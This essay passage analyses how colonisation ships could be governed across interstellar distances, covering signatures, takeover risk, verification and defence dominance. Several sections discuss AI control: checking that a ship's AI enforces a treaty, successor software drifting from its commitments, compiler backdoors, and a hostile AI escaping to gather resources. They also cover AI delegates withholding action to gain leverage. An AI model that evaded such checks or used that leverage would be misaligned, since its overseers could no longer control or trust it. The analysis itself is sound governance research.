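| Average speed | Furthest colony | Furthest that can report home | Furthest that can get an answer | Share of the territory that can get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 8.3 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 12.5 per cent |
| 0.8c | 13.3 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 5.7 per cent |
| 0.99c | 16.4 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 3.8 per cent |

If the ships travel faster than about 0.26c, reports from more than half of the territory can never reach Earth. Near the speed of light, the share rises to seven-eighths. People on Earth could send orders to every ship but would never hear from most of them. The orders would have to cover whatever the ships might find, because few ships could ask a question and get a reply.

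Nearby colonies would have far more contact. Olson estimates that Earth could exchange roughly 2,770 signals with NGC 300, a large galaxy just outside our Local Group, and about 70 with the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away. Gravity holds the Local Group together, so the expansion of the universe doesn't limit the number of signals exchanged within it.

### Keys that have to last for millions of years

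The public key on a ship has to stay unbroken until the orders arrive, and people have badly misjudged how long their codes would last. In 1977 the inventors of RSA challenged readers of *Scientific American* to split a 129-digit number into its prime factors. One of them estimated that this would take 40 quadrillion years, but volunteers did it in 1994. That same year, a mathematician showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly factor much longer numbers.

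Signatures that rely only on hash functions are probably a safer choice. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport described such a scheme in 1979. For each binary digit of the fingerprint, Alice writes down two random secrets, one for 0 and one for 1. She runs the secrets through a hash function and puts the results on the ship. To sign a message, she reveals the secret that matches each digit of its fingerprint, and the ship hashes these and compares the results with its list. Forging her signature would mean running a good hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do. She can safely use each set of secrets only once, because signing a second message reveals more of them. But the ship may need only one order, and it could carry the hashes of several sets. In 2024 the American standards agency NIST approved a descendant of this method that can sign many messages with one key.

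Nobody is likely to guess the secrets. If each secret and its hash were 1,024 binary digits long, even a quantum computer would need about 10¹⁵⁴ steps to find one by trial and error. Suppose each step used only the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one digit at 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, the lowest temperature Ord expects the universe to reach. The search would still take about 10¹⁰¹ joules, while he estimates that everything within reach amounts to 10⁷⁰ joules. A computer that never erased anything could avoid this energy use, but it would still need to carry out all the steps. The more realistic danger is that somebody finds a flaw in the hash function, as researchers did with the popular MD5 after 13 years. Ships could guard against this by requiring two signatures that rely on unrelated mathematics.

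Alice could also send a new public key, signed with the old one, if her method began to look weak. But a ship a million light-years away wouldn't receive it for a million years, and a codebreaker ten light-years from the ship would have nearly all that time to break the old key. Her original method therefore has to stay secure until the new key arrives, which would take billions of years for the furthest ships.

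A thief who steals Alice's private key can send the ship forged orders. If he sends one from Earth a day before she notices, her cancellation will leave a day later and never catch up with it. To leave time for a cancellation to arrive, she can have the ship wait, say, 1,000 years before carrying out any order. The expansion of the universe stretches the gap between two signals by the same factor as their wavelengths, so a ship that receives the order after cosmic distances have tripled would have to wait 3,000 years to give her the same 1,000 years to cancel. The ship could work out the delay from how much the signal's wavelength had stretched.

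### If somebody takes over at home

Signatures show who approved an order, but not whether they were free to refuse or had thought it through. A dictator who captured all the signatories could make them sign whatever he wanted, and every ship would obey. Christiano was more worried about this than about people at home going wrong on their own, because people abroad could be captured too.

The risk of a takeover grows with the time people take to decide. If it is 0.1 per cent a year, it reaches about 1 per cent over ten years, 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over 1,000 years. At that rate, a scheme meant to give people plenty of time to think would probably end with the ships taking orders from a dictator. This seems a strong reason not to use it for anything like MacAskill's 10,000-year reflection, unless people had first made takeovers extremely unlikely.

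As Olson points out, a dictator who cared only about what happened at home would gain nothing from colonies too far away to send anything back. But a dictator with a religion or ideology to spread might want those colonies as much as any others.

The parties could make capture harder by keeping the signatories far apart. If one group lived at Alpha Centauri, a dictator would have to conquer that system too. But it is 4.4 light-years away, so a negotiation with a hundred rounds of offers and replies would take almost 900 years. The parties could also build the ships to refuse certain orders, such as an order to attack other colonies, or send delegates on them to judge whether a message was genuine and sensible. However, those delegates could also reject a legitimate order that they disliked.

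### Emergencies before the orders arrive

Settlers in the solar system would face a delay too, though a shorter one. A signal to Mars can take 24 minutes, and The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* argues that a rule from Earth is of little use if it arrives after the emergency is over. It suggests that emergency powers may have to be built into a settlement's software. A ship 100 light-years away would wait 200 years for an answer, so it would need standing orders for attacks, breakdowns and the arrival of a rival ship at the same star.

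Those orders could lead the ship to use up the resources it is supposed to save. Olson quotes Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent AI that cared only about its home planet might still gather resources from the rest of the cosmos to keep strengthening the planet's defences. A ship that has to keep a galaxy safe might turn most of it into fortifications. Alice could limit her ship to using one star in every thousand for defence, but Bob might then attack with two in every thousand. If her ship relies on Sandberg's deterrent of destroying resources before an invader can take them, she also has to decide in advance how much she would rather destroy than let Bob have.

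### If no orders come

The message might never arrive. People at home could die out, lose a cryptographic key or go on arguing forever, and a slow deliberation would be hard to distinguish from extinction aboard a ship that had heard nothing. Regular signed updates confirming that talks were continuing would help, but only while the updates kept arriving.

The parties could also set a deadline. A ship that has stopped needs to wait for its instructions no longer than people took to decide on them. A pact that gave people 10,000 years to decide could therefore tell every ship to wait 10,000 years after stopping, or longer where the expansion of space had stretched the delay. If no instructions had arrived by then, the ship would follow a default rule.

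| Default rule | What happens to the territory | Who might want to block the message |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | It stays unused, even if everyone at home is dead | People who want wilderness |
| Follow the owner's wishes at departure | A hasty opinion decides | The owner |
| Let delegates aboard decide | It depends on the minds aboard | The delegates |
| Predict the bargain | It depends on whether the ships make the same prediction | Whoever the prediction favours |
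| Give up the claim | Neighbours can take it | The neighbours |

Waiting until the deadline and then letting delegates decide seems better than the alternatives, because it leaves the question open the longest and still puts the territory to use if everyone at home has died. But the ships would then have to carry delegates, which makes the scheme less simple.

The default rule also affects the bargain, because it determines what each party gets if talks fail. Suppose Bob's ships have claimed 80 per cent of the territory and Alice's 20 per cent, and an agreement would raise the value of the whole territory by 20 per cent because neither side would need defences. If the default is that each side uses what it has claimed, the Nash solution gives Bob 90 per cent of the original value and Alice 30 per cent. If the default is that all the territory stays idle, and neither side values idle territory,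 each gets 60 per cent. Bob and Alice would therefore have to agree on the default before the ships left, when each could probably guess which rule would favour them. If Carol wanted the stars left alone and the default was to wait forever, she could get exactly that by refusing to sign.

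## Keeping agreements between rivals and across distance

Bob can promise that his ships will respect Alice's share of the universe, carry her delegate and obey only orders they have both signed. Once the ships have left, she can do very little if he breaks his word. Her best chance to check on him is before they leave, while the ships are within reach and he still needs her agreement.

Arms inspectors on Earth mostly count things. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and inspectors could visit bases to check the numbers. Alice would learn little from counting what a colonisation ship carries, because a machine that can turn an asteroid into a factory can also turn it into weapons. She needs to know what the ship's software and passengers will do after they arrive.

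### Checking a ship before it leaves

MacAskill outlines an agreement of this kind in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Two countries could train AI systems to understand and enforce a treaty, and make all their police and military machines follow it. Each country would have to verify that the other's machines would follow the treaty. MacAskill thinks such verification is possible in principle if researchers learn to understand an AI system from its neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. So far they can do this only in part.

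Bob may not want Alice to inspect his ship fully, since that would also show her how to defeat it. Inspections of nuclear warheads raise the same problem. A device could examine the warhead and display only a yes or a no, but each side worries that the other has tampered with it. Arms-control researchers have suggested that the host build many copies of the device and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

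Alice and Bob could treat a ship's computers in the same way. Suppose Bob builds 20 identical computers. Alice picks ten to dismantle, and the other ten fly and make decisions by majority vote. Bob needs at least six corrupted computers aboard to control the ship. If he corrupts six, the chance that Alice picks none of them is about 0.5 per cent. This assumes that she would recognise a corrupted computer when she took it apart. The method also does not protect against a design flaw that all 20 share.

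Joint construction would help with shared flaws, because engineers from both sides would design the ship and watch each other make the parts. But the flaw might be in their tools. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a way to corrupt a compiler, which translates human-readable code into machine instructions, so that it adds a back door to other programs and to new versions of itself. Nobody could find the back door by reading the code. Alice and Bob would therefore need to make their tools together too, and the tools that made those tools. Even then, if Bob's engineers were much better than Alice's, he could probably hide something from her.

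A delegate aboard the ship could keep watching after launch. But if Alice's delegate ran on Bob's computers and saw only through his cameras, Bob could show it a fictitious voyage. The delegate would need its own computer and sensors, which might not fit on a 30-gram probe. It would also need some power over the ship, such as a key needed to start the factory. But it could then refuse to start the factory until Bob's delegate gave Alice a larger share, so Bob would want protection from Alice's delegate too.

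### Programs that read each other

In a 2004 paper on what he called "program equilibrium", the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way to make promises conditional. Suppose Alice and Bob can each cooperate or cheat. They get 3 units each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

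Tennenholtz supposed that each player submits a program that reads the other's before choosing. Alice's program might cooperate if Bob's is identical and cheat otherwise. If Bob submits the same program, they both get 3. If he submits anything else, Alice's program cheats and he gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

Alice could program her ships to respect the border only if Bob's ships carried the same rule. But if her program compared the two rules literally, it would treat a harmless extra comma as a breach. Oesterheld suggested a more forgiving program in 2019. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, they simulate each other for about 100 rounds on average before one cooperates outright, and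 the simulations above it then copy that choice. Against this program, a program that always cheated would average only 1.04 units.

The mathematics assumes that each program reads the one that will actually make the decision. Bob could show Alice an honest program and install a different one, so she still has to inspect the ship. Even if she reads the right program before departure, his ship could rewrite it a thousand years later, while hers may still be following the agreement made with the old version.

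### Hidden ships and unfaithful successors

Bob could also launch a ship in secret while letting Alice inspect every ship he admits to having. She might detect his preparations, but she would have to stop all of his hidden ships, because one may be enough if ships can copy themselves. If he has 20 and inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, they will almost certainly catch him cheating, but there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one ship gets away.

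The agreement could limit what someone gained by secretly launching a ship. It could list the owner of every star system, so that colonies would treat any unlisted settlement as trespassing. This helps only if the colonies can remove trespassers. If star systems are easier to defend than to capture, whoever sent a hidden ship that arrived first could ignore the list.

Even a ship launched in good faith will need new computers and software. If it replaces its control software 1,000 times, and each replacement has one chance in 1,000 of weakening its commitment to the treaty, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will do so. Forethought suggests reloading the original treaty-enforcing AI to check its successors. If the original caught 99 per cent of the harmful changes, the risk would fall to about 1 per cent. But it might not understand a successor far more capable than itself, and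 a colony that wanted to break the treaty could look for changes that the original would miss.

### Punishing a breach light-years away

Suppose Bob's colony attacks a neighbour d light-years from Alice's nearest fleet. She learns of it after d years, and a force with speed v then takes dc/v years to get there. The colony has to answer for the attack only after

d(1 + c/v)

years, even if Alice sends the force immediately.

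| Distance from the breach | Force at 0.5c | Force at 0.8c | Force at 0.99c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 light-years | 13 years | 10 years | 9 years |
| 100 light-years | 300 years | 225 years | 201 years |
| 100,000 light-years | 300,000 years | 225,000 years | 201,000 years |
| 2.5 million light-years | 7.5 million years | 5.6 million years | 5.0 million years |

A colony could change a great deal in the 225 years before Alice's force arrived. On the 31-year schedule for taking Mercury apart, it could complete a swarm of solar collectors with nearly two centuries left. It might also see the force coming, because light from the launch would reach it 25 years before ships travelling at 0.8c, or one year before ships travelling at 0.99c.

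However fast the ships are, the delay in years can't fall below twice the distance in light-years, so shortening it further requires stationing the force closer. A fleet one light-year from the breach could respond in just over two years at 0.8c, and guards in the same system might need only hours or days. This is why Forethought proposes putting a nightwatchman on every probe. But Alice would then rely on those guards for as long as the colony lasted, and would have to verify them as carefully as the ships.

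### Groups that flee

A group that expects punishment may leave before it comes. In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) considered criminals pursued by police and weak groups under pressure from powerful ones. They thought competing groups would most likely either flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light or expand in every direction to claim as many resources as possible. They also thought any reasonably large spacefaring group could do either relatively easily if factories could keep building more factories.

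If a group leaves at 0.9c and pursuers follow ten years later at 0.99c, they catch it 110 years after it left. If both travel at 0.99c, the pursuers never close the gap. Sandberg pointed out that a group can escape permanently by settling somewhere its pursuers can no longer reach, and that even a slower group might manage this with a large enough head start.

With a ten-year head start, a group travelling at 0.99c could reach only about eight galaxies that equally fast pursuers never could, based on Ord's estimate of how many galaxies become unreachable each year and Armstrong and Sandberg's count of 4.1 billion reachable at that speed. Those eight would be at the edge of the group's range, and coasting there would take well over 100 billion years. The group would do better to pick a nearer galaxy and rely on the pursuers not knowing which one.

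A powerful coalition might therefore expand everywhere first so that fugitives have nowhere to go, as Armstrong and colleagues also suggested. This could work, but whoever controlled the coalition's ships would hold nearly everything the agreement was meant to divide. Weaker parties would have good reason to oppose a police force like this, or to leave before it was ready.

### Whether a colony could hold its ground

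Sandberg's deterrent is the threat to destroy resources before an invader can take them. Suppose a system is worth 100 units and an attacker must use up 20 units to take it. If the defenders can destroy more than 80 units before they lose, the attacker ends up worse off.

The defenders would find it hard to convince the attacker that they would burn everything. If he offers to leave them ten units, they do better to surrender than to carry out the threat, and he knows that. They could build a machine that would carry it out whatever they wanted at the time, but the machine would have to run for as long as the colony did. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of going off by accident each year, it would have a 63 per cent chance of destroying the system within a million years.

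The AI researcher Beren Millidge reached a more general conclusion in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, though he cautioned that he isn't a physicist and could be wrong about specific points. He considered mature civilisations that each control a galaxy and have to fight with lasers, very fast projectiles or invasion fleets. A whole galaxy's lasers firing together could destroy a planet like Earth within milliseconds and without warning. But attackers in Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away, would see their targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Over those 5 million years, a habitat that changed its speed by just one kilometre a second could end up 17 light-years from where they aimed.

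Projectiles can correct their aim on the way, and at 0.9c each kilogram carries as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT. But at that speed the light from their launch would reach the defenders about 280,000 years before the projectiles, and a small push could make them miss. Unlike projectiles, invaders have to stop, and Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) counts their need to carry braking fuel as a fundamental weakness. A fusion-powered ship travelling at 0.8c needs a launch mass about 10,000 times its payload on Sandberg's 2018 figures, which are more optimistic than those he and Armstrong used in 2013.

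Attackers do much better at short range. Over 100 light-years, a laser's aim is only 200 years out of date, and a projectile at 0.9c gives the target 11 years' warning. In orbit around Earth, attackers may already have the advantage. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better weapons, easier movement in space and better tracking of objects there all favour attackers and make conflict more likely. The essay *Colder Wars* predicts that mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that discouraged nuclear attack in the Cold War, won't work in outer space, and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain.

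Leaving resources in space unused may also create a weakness. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, a self-described quick draft, imagines friendly AI systems that defend Earth but stay out of space. A hostile AI that escaped could use the resources there to build a laser with a beam wider than Earth. The draft concludes that defenders must use enough resources to defeat any weapon someone could build from the rest. A reader replied that Earth could easily wreck such a large, thin structure with a projectile. The author tended to agree, but thought a hostile AI could gather its resources further out. Any pact that leaves most of the universe's resources unused while people deliberate would therefore need some way to guard them.

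In a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values have inherent disadvantages in competition. He concluded that the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least from locust-like value systems, despite the risks of doing so. One reader thought defence dominance was about 80 per cent likely, since whoever arrived first could hold a place by using a small fraction of its resources for defence. On that view, letting the locusts compete freely would lose only about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. But the reader also acknowledged that the most efficient large structures might be easy targets because they can't dodge. A colony that had to do without them would give up far more for its safety than the resources it put into weapons.

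Most of these arguments compare civilisations that have had plenty of time to prepare. A ship that has just landed has no swarm, no sensors spread across the system and perhaps no weapons. If it takes 40 years to bring a system into use, as Armstrong and Sandberg estimated, a rival that arrives within that time may face a defender hardly stronger than itself. Defence could then fail during the few decades when rivals are settling who owns what, even if it is dominant for billions of years afterwards.

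### War without a common authority

In a 2018 paper, the philosopher Émile Torres predicted that space colonists would evolve into many species with their own cultures, religions and politics. Torres argued that no authority could keep the peace across the distances between them, so they would live in constant fear of one another and often fight. Torres took the idea from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought that people without a common power over them would live in a state of war.

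The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He thought that defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage in intelligence, supplies and the ability to concentrate their forces, unless one side had far better technology. They could also destroy most of what an invader wanted. Even if people had settled 99 per cent of the galaxy's stars, an invader could choose from billions of undefended ones instead. Torres had also raised the possibility of weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculated that scattering the Milky Way's stars would take the energy in more than 3,000 Suns and at least tens of millions of years, which would give the other side time to prepare.

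He also expected colonists who no longer depended on biological evolution to lose their evolved aggression and attachment to territory. This seems the weakest part of his reply. The rivals in Sandberg's model race because they would lose every star by waiting, not because they are aggressive. Ćirković himself argued that an AI whose goal was to build as many spaceships as possible would quickly defeat one whose goal was to make paperclips, and would then be more likely to spread its values through the universe. If so, competition would keep favouring expansion even if colonists lost those evolved traits.

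His point about Earth is stronger. Technology and greater freedom may also make people there much more diverse, and hostile groups on one planet can reach each other far more easily than groups in different star systems can. If diversity leads to war, staying on Earth doesn't prevent it. Ćirković thought that suppressing diversity had caused far worse atrocities than diversity had, and he found Torres's willingness to give up some freedoms for peace repugnant.

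Daniel Deudney, a scholar of international relations, is more worried about the solar system. In his book *Dark Skies* (2020), he warned that colonies might fight Earth or each other and that somebody might redirect an asteroid as a weapon. If people on Earth felt threatened, their own government could become a tyranny. He therefore thought humanity should not settle space on a large scale, even once it had the technology.

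Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, agreed that unregulated expansion would be dangerous, but thought a federation could make expansion safe. Colonies would belong to the federation from their founding. They would manage their own affairs, while the federation kept the peace between them and guaranteed their people's rights. His model was the United States, which began with 13 states and added 37 more without any of them becoming a dictatorship. He acknowledged the Civil War but thought the states would have fought more wars without a union.

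Crawford argued that the solar system isn't too big for one government, using Deudney's idea of "effective distance", the time a message takes. A letter from New Hampshire to Georgia could take weeks in 1787, whereas a signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto. But governments also need to send people and equipment. In 1787 a company of soldiers could travel at roughly the speed of a letter, but an expedition to Mars takes about seven months with present rockets.

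Crawford made his case only for the solar system, and his comparison doesn't hold even for the nearest star. A federation that could tolerate a four-week delay could have members at most 0.08 light-years away, and Alpha Centauri is more than fifty times further. Ćirković thought delays of years or decades were comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people lived much longer. That seems generous, since most messages crossed the Roman Empire in weeks or months. Crawford's idea of setting up the institutions before the colonies still applies, but each colony would need to hold most of the federation's powers itself.

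### What Alice and Bob should want to know

If defence is strong, Alice and Bob hardly need anyone to enforce the border between them. Suppose an attacker has to spend 100 units of resources to overcome each unit spent on defence. Bob can then hold off a neighbour as rich as himself with 1 per cent of his resources, or a coalition ten times as rich with 10 per cent, so he has no need to attack Alice first even if he distrusts her completely.

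The starting shares would then be very hard to change. Forethought points out that under a finders-keepers rule, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began could stay that way indefinitely. An auction would do the same for the richest groups, and even an allocation based on principle could lock in a mistaken principle. Owners could still trade or give away star systems, but their later holdings would depend heavily on their starting shares. Conquest, which has been one of the main ways political systems replace each other, would stop.

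An end to conquest would also protect tyrants. If Bob's colony keeps slaves, the same 10 per cent of its resources would protect it from ten colonies that wanted to free them. Neighbours could argue or refuse to trade, but a self-sufficient colony might ignore them. Any rule about how owners treat their people would therefore have to be enforced from inside, by delegates or machines that the owners had accepted before departure. Owners who expected to want slaves would presumably refuse, and Alice would have to decide whether to let those owners leave.

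If attackers have a large advantage, neither side can feel secure. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold half of the resources, and whoever strikes first has a 90 per cent chance of taking everything that survives. If a war would destroy 40 per cent of the total, striking first gives Alice an average of 54 per cent, which is more than the 50 per cent she has in peace. If it would destroy half, striking first gives her only 45 per cent, so she would prefer peace if she trusted Bob. But being attacked would leave her with 5 per cent on average, so if she thinks the chance that Bob is about to strike is above 11 per cent, she gets more on average by striking first.

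Alice and Bob would both gain a great deal from a treaty but would struggle to keep one. From 100 light-years away, Alice sees what Bob's colony was doing a century ago, and a reassuring message takes another century to arrive. They could agree not to settle near each other, or not to build weapons that could reach the other side, but each would have to trust the other's checks before departure far more than if defence were strong. Colonies that could defend themselves might tolerate a small chance of a hidden ship, but the same chance could start a war if they couldn't.

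### Dangers that spread from one settlement

Stone argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that a few dangers would make even strong borders useless. He suggests that a single settlement might be able to start something that destroys a whole galactic civilisation. His examples include unstoppable self-copying machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space changes to a lower-energy state. The change would destroy everything in its path and spread at almost the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming.

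The risk of a disaster such as vacuum decay grows with the number of places where someone could cause it, by accident or deliberately. If each of a million settlements has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing such a disaster in any year, the chance that at least one does so within 1,000 years is 63 per cent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, or whether vacuum decay can happen at all. Ćirković criticised Torres for treating it as a serious possibility, calling the physics pure speculation. The reader of Carlsmith's talk who considered defence dominance likely estimated a chance of around 40 per cent that somebody could cause something like vacuum decay, based on reports from better-informed people.

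Self-copying machines might be a conventional military problem, and well-prepared colonies could perhaps destroy them as they arrived. Vacuum decay would leave nobody to punish the offender. A rule against it would be useful only if it stopped every settlement from trying, so each would need some form of internal supervision. That supervision could leave nearly everything else alone, but it couldn't allow exceptions. Cosmic expansion would offer some protection, because the decay couldn't spread faster than light and would never reach colonies that had already moved out of its range. However, nobody near its source could police those colonies.

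### Rules before contact is lost

Sandberg worried more about the waste that could follow if groups lost contact without good ground rules than about the matter a race to colonise space would use up, because nobody can enforce coordination across the distances between them.

His figure for the possible loss, a factor of 10³⁰, comes from a paper he wrote with Armstrong and Ćirković. Erasing one binary digit of information takes a minimum amount of energy,

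E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is a constant of nature. A computer that runs at a tenth of the temperature can therefore erase ten times as many digits with the same energy. Space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. As the universe expands, it will cool over more than a trillion years to around 10⁻³⁰ degrees, so each unit of energy would allow about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. On this reasoning, using up all the ordinary matter in a galaxy today would buy no more computing than a hundred million tonnes would then, about the mass of an asteroid a few hundred metres across.

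If Sandberg is right, a war could destroy almost all of the future's value even if both sides won territory, because each would burn energy it could have used later. A colony that expected an attack would also have no reason to save anything.

In 2019 the physicist Charles Bennett, with Hanson and Riedel, replied to that paper, arguing that computers don't have to release their waste heat into the background of space. The universe still contains vast amounts of orderly matter, and computers can use up some of that order to erase information, one digit for each digit's worth of order. They can do this as well now as later, so waiting for a colder universe doesn't bring the gain of 10³⁰. This looks like a serious objection, and it would remove the main physical reason for making everyone leave their resources idle for a trillion years.

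Sandberg's warning doesn't depend on the disputed factor, since matter burned in a war can't be used at any temperature. But the dispute affects which rules Alice and Bob should write. If waiting multiplies the value of resources by 10³⁰, they should build strict limits on early resource use into every ship, including limits on how much it can use for defence. If it doesn't, each can safely let the other start using their share at once, as long as neither uses it to attack.
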